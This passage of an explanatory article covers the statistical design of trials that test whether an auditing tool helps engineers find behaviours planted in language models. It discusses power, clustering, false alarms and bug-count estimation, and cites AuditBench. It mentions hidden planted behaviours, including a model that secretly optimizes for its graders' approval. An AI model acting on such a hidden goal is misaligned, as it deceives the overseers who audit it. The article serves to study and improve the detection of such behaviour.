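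$$k = \frac{0.49 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} = \frac{0.365}{0.875} \approx 42\%$$

This assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among all eight options. If they could rule out four, they would guess right 25% of the time, and $k$ would be only 32%. The formula also fails when a tool misleads people. For the method whose fork images led only 1% of people to choose the fork, it gives −13%, but a share of people can't be negative.

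The correction increases both the difference between two arms and its margin of error by about 14%. It therefore gives a better estimate of how many people recognised the trigger, but does not strengthen the evidence for a difference.

The appliance company avoids the problem by asking for written reports. But a judge has to decide whether a report matches the planted bug, and may accept a vague or wrong one. Suppose this happens with 2% of wrong reports. An investigator who submits ten independent wrong guesses then has a good chance of getting credit for one:

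$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

With three guesses, the figure is about 6%. (AuditBench's judge read all ten guesses together, so its errors may not have added up in this way.)

False credit shrinks the measured uplift if the same share of failures gets it in every arm. Suppose engineers really find the bug 20% of the time without a tool and 40% of the time with it. If 18% of the failures in each arm get credit anyway, the measured rates are 34.4% and 50.8%, so the measured uplift is 16.4 points instead of 20.

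False credit is more misleading when it differs between arms. A tool that produces many ideas may lead investigators to use all ten guesses, while investigators without it run out of ideas after four. If nobody ever finds the real bug, the first group still scores 18% and the second 8%. The tool appears to add 10 points even though it helped nobody find the bug.

The company can measure the judge's error rate by giving it reports about one model along with the planted bug of another, and counting how many reports it accepts. Szablewski and colleagues estimated chance agreement in a similar way.

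### How many audits?

Suppose the company expects engineers to find the bug 35% of the time with the helper model, and would buy the NLA if it raised this to 50%. The number of audits it needs depends on how much risk of error it will tolerate. It accepts a 5% chance of concluding that there is a difference when there isn't one, and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The second probability is called the test's power.

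If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates in the two arms, the number of independent audits needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 35% and 50%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2275 + 0.25)}{0.0225} \approx 167$$

Smaller differences take many more audits to detect. Detecting half the improvement, from 35% to 42.5%, would take about 660 audits per arm. With 20 audits per arm, the NLA would have to raise success from 35% to about 75% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many human studies are therefore too small to detect an improvement that would be well worth having.

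### Why 16 runs on one model aren't 16 trials

AI agents can do far more audits than engineers, so the company could run an agent 16 times on each of 11 models and have 176 audits per arm. These may be too few even if they meet the number calculated above, because that calculation assumes independent trials. If a bug is hard to find, it will be hard in most of the 16 runs. Repeated runs measure how well the agent does on that bug, but give little evidence of how it would do on others.

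Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the same problem in ordinary tests of language models, where there are questions instead of buggy models. One of his examples assumes that the chance of a right answer varies evenly between questions, from 0% to 100%. If the same is true of models with bugs, the variance of one run on a random model is 1/4. Of this, 1/12 comes from which model it is and 1/6 from luck in the run. Averaging $K$ runs on one model reduces only the luck, so the variance of the average is

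$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

For 16 runs this is about 0.094, or 1/4 divided by 2.7. The 16 runs therefore give about as much information as 2.7 independent trials, and even a million runs on the same model would give only as much as three. The company's 176 audits are equivalent to about 29 independent trials.

Such a large variation in difficulty isn't far-fetched. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent almost always identified some behaviours and almost never identified others.

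Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for results within a group being alike. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. For audits, all results involving the same bug should form one group. AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 behaviours between them, so the effective sample size for estimating how a tool would do on a new behaviour is closer to 14 than to 56. With so few groups, even clustered standard errors are unreliable.

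*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. The calculations for accurate standard errors are easy to automate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles repeated runs and paired questions, and all its methods are decades old, according to its documentation.

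### Testing both arms on the same models

If one arm happens to get easier bugs, it will do better whatever the tool. Using the same models in both arms removes this problem, and it also reduces the number of models needed. Miller's formula for the number of models is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $K$ is the number of runs per model in each arm, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure chance variation between runs in the two arms. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, measures how much the tool's true effect varies from model to model. It is small if the same models are hard in both arms.

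The table shows how many models a test needs to detect a 15-point difference, assuming as before that difficulty varies evenly, and also that the two arms' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across models.

| Runs per model in each arm | Different models in each arm | Same models in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 per arm | 146 in total |
| 4 | 88 per arm | 59 in total |
| 16 | 66 per arm | 37 in total |
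| Unlimited | 59 per arm | 30 in total |

(The first figure is slightly above 167 because average success here is about 50% in both arms. Miller's own worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 removes a third of the variance between questions, but his formula gives a half, which is the figure used here.)

With 16 runs per model, using the same models reduces the total number of models from 132 to 37. Planting a bug and checking the result takes much more work than running an agent again, so this saves a lot of effort.

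Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the saving can be even larger when researchers compare language models. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so pairing removes much of the variation between questions. Most of the remaining variation is random and can be averaged out over repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models normally have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing and averaging reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

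Audits may benefit less from using the same models in both arms, because different tools make different bugs easy to find. In AuditBench, for example, Petri's transcripts helped the agent with some behaviours and hindered it with others. If the two arms' success rates were uncorrelated, a test on the same models would need as many models as the middle column gives for each arm. The company should therefore estimate the correlation in a small pilot before it decides how many bugs to plant.

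In the invented test, engineers audit each of the 48 buggy models once in each arm. Under the table's assumptions, their part of the test has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 26 points. If an AI agent also audits each model eight times in each arm, the agent's part can detect an uplift of about 14 points. But this is the uplift for the agent, and the engineers' results are still needed to tell whether people benefit in roughly the same way.

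The company should also decide beforehand what would count as no useful uplift, say anything under 5 points. "No significant difference" could mean that the NLA is useless or that the test was too small. The agent's results will have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even a measured uplift of zero couldn't rule out a useful one. Ruling it out would take at least four times as many models.

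### False alarms

The 24 clean models show how often engineers report a bug that isn't there. If nobody raises a false alarm with the NLA, the true rate could still be about 12%, because at that rate engineers would get all 24 right about 5% of the time.

Suppose instead that with the NLA, engineers find the planted bug in half of the buggy models and raise a false alarm on a quarter of the clean ones. The test then produces 24 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so 80% of alarms are correct. But two thirds of the test models have a bug, and real versions may have one far less often. If 10 of 100 new versions have a bug, the engineers will find 5 of those bugs and raise about 22 false alarms on the other 90 versions, so fewer than one alarm in five will be correct.

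Whether this is acceptable depends on how easily the engineers can check an alarm. They can test a report about lawyers and refunds in minutes by removing the word "lawyer" from a prompt. They have no similarly quick test for a report that the model secretly optimizes for its graders' approval, and a tool that produces many such reports may take more time than it saves.

A tool can also make engineers more willing to report bugs without making them better at telling buggy models from clean ones. Correct reports and false alarms then both become more common. To check for this, the company asks engineers for a probability with each verdict. It can then compare the arms at the same false alarm rate, for example by counting only reports above 70% in one arm and above 85% in another.

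A clean model has no planted bugs, but it may have others. For example, an engineer may correctly report that a clean model gives the wrong warranty period for dishwashers. The company therefore edits prompts to test every report that doesn't match a planted bug, and counts a report as a false alarm only if it fails this test.

### Estimating how many natural bugs are left

Confirmed reports of natural bugs can be used to compare tools without knowing how many bugs there are in total. If engineers confirm 30 bugs with the NLA and 20 with the helper model, on the same models and in the same time, the NLA did better. Before a release, the company also wants to know how many bugs remain, and software engineers have two methods for estimating this.

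The first is error seeding. The article *Software Quality* attributes it to Harlan Mills, who described it in a 1972 report for IBM. One member of a team plants a known number of errors in a program and the others look for errors of any kind. The method assumes that they find the same share of natural errors as of planted ones. If they find $s$ of the $S$ planted errors, along with $n$ natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is

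$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

For example, the appliance company could plant 10 bugs in a single model. If its engineers find 5 of the planted bugs and 8 natural ones, they would estimate that the model has 16 natural bugs, 8 of which they haven't found.

This estimate of the remaining bugs is much too low if planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones. If the engineers find half of the planted bugs but only a quarter of the natural ones, the 8 natural bugs they found come from a total of 32, and 24 remain. The usual ways of planting behaviour in language models can leave marks that make the behaviour easier to find, so the method will tend to make a model look safer than it is.

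In ordinary software, planted errors can also be too hard to detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche compared three kinds of fault in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005). They had 38 real faults from a program developed at the European Space Agency, and faults that experienced programmers had planted by hand in seven smaller programs and tried to make realistic. They also made thousands of "mutants" of all eight programs with automatic changes, such as deleting a statement or replacing a plus with a minus. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases and measured the share of faults each set detected.

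The mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults, but the faults planted by hand were harder. A mechanical procedure may therefore match the difficulty of real bugs better than people who try to make bugs realistic. The evidence is limited, because only one program had real faults and the faults planted by hand were in other programs. Language models also have no established equivalent of a mutant. Making small random changes to the training data and keeping whatever odd behaviour results might come closest, but nobody would know in advance what that behaviour would be.

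*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard, and the researchers took this as support for treating the two as roughly equal. But errors of the same type were not equally hard, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. Similarly, training a language model to give unnecessary refunds could correct an existing tendency to be rude about refunds.

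The second method, capture-recapture, needs no planted bugs. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks. In software inspections, two inspectors working separately take the place of the two catches. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates this use to 1992.

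Suppose one auditor finds 12 natural bugs, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's bugs. If she finds half of all bugs, then her 10 are half of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they have found 16 different bugs, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that both auditors examine the same unchanged model, which is easy to arrange, and that they work independently. If both use the same NLA, it will lead them to the same bugs, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The overlap will be too small and the estimate too high if one uses a tool that reveals only political bias and the other uses a tool that reveals only coding errors.

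Finally, the estimate assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Suppose a model has 10 easy bugs, each of which an auditor finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, each found 10% of the time. On average, each of two auditors finds 12 bugs, and 8.4 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is $12 \times 12 / 8.4 \approx 17$ bugs, but there are 40. Together the auditors have found about 16, so they would conclude that they had nearly finished.

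*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates were again generally too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the estimates were too low, and proposed correcting them using experience from earlier inspections. A company that has never learned the true number of bugs in any of its models has no such experience.

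Small changes in the overlap also change the estimate a lot. With 4 shared bugs instead of 6, it rises from 20 to 30. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer a range to a single number. With language models, the overlap partly depends on judgement. If one auditor reports that the model gives refunds to people who mention lawyers and the other reports that it gives them to people who make threats, somebody has to decide whether this is one bug or two.

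Neither method can count bugs that no auditor could find with the available tools. The estimates are most useful as a warning. If two auditors find almost none of the same bugs, there are probably many more to find, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain.

### A checklist

1. Before the test, write down the task, the budget, the main comparison and what counts as a correct report.
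2. Don't tell investigators whether a particular model has a bug.
3. Compare the tool with the best cheap alternative as well as with no tool, and give everyone time to practise.
4. Keep the test bugs secret from the tool's developers.
5. Include clean models and one obvious bug, and check every model for bugs nobody meant to plant.
6. Measure how often the judge accepts a wrong report.
7. Base the sample size on the number of different bugs, not the number of runs, and use the same models in every arm.
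8. Confirm reports of natural bugs by experiment, and give a range for the number that remain.
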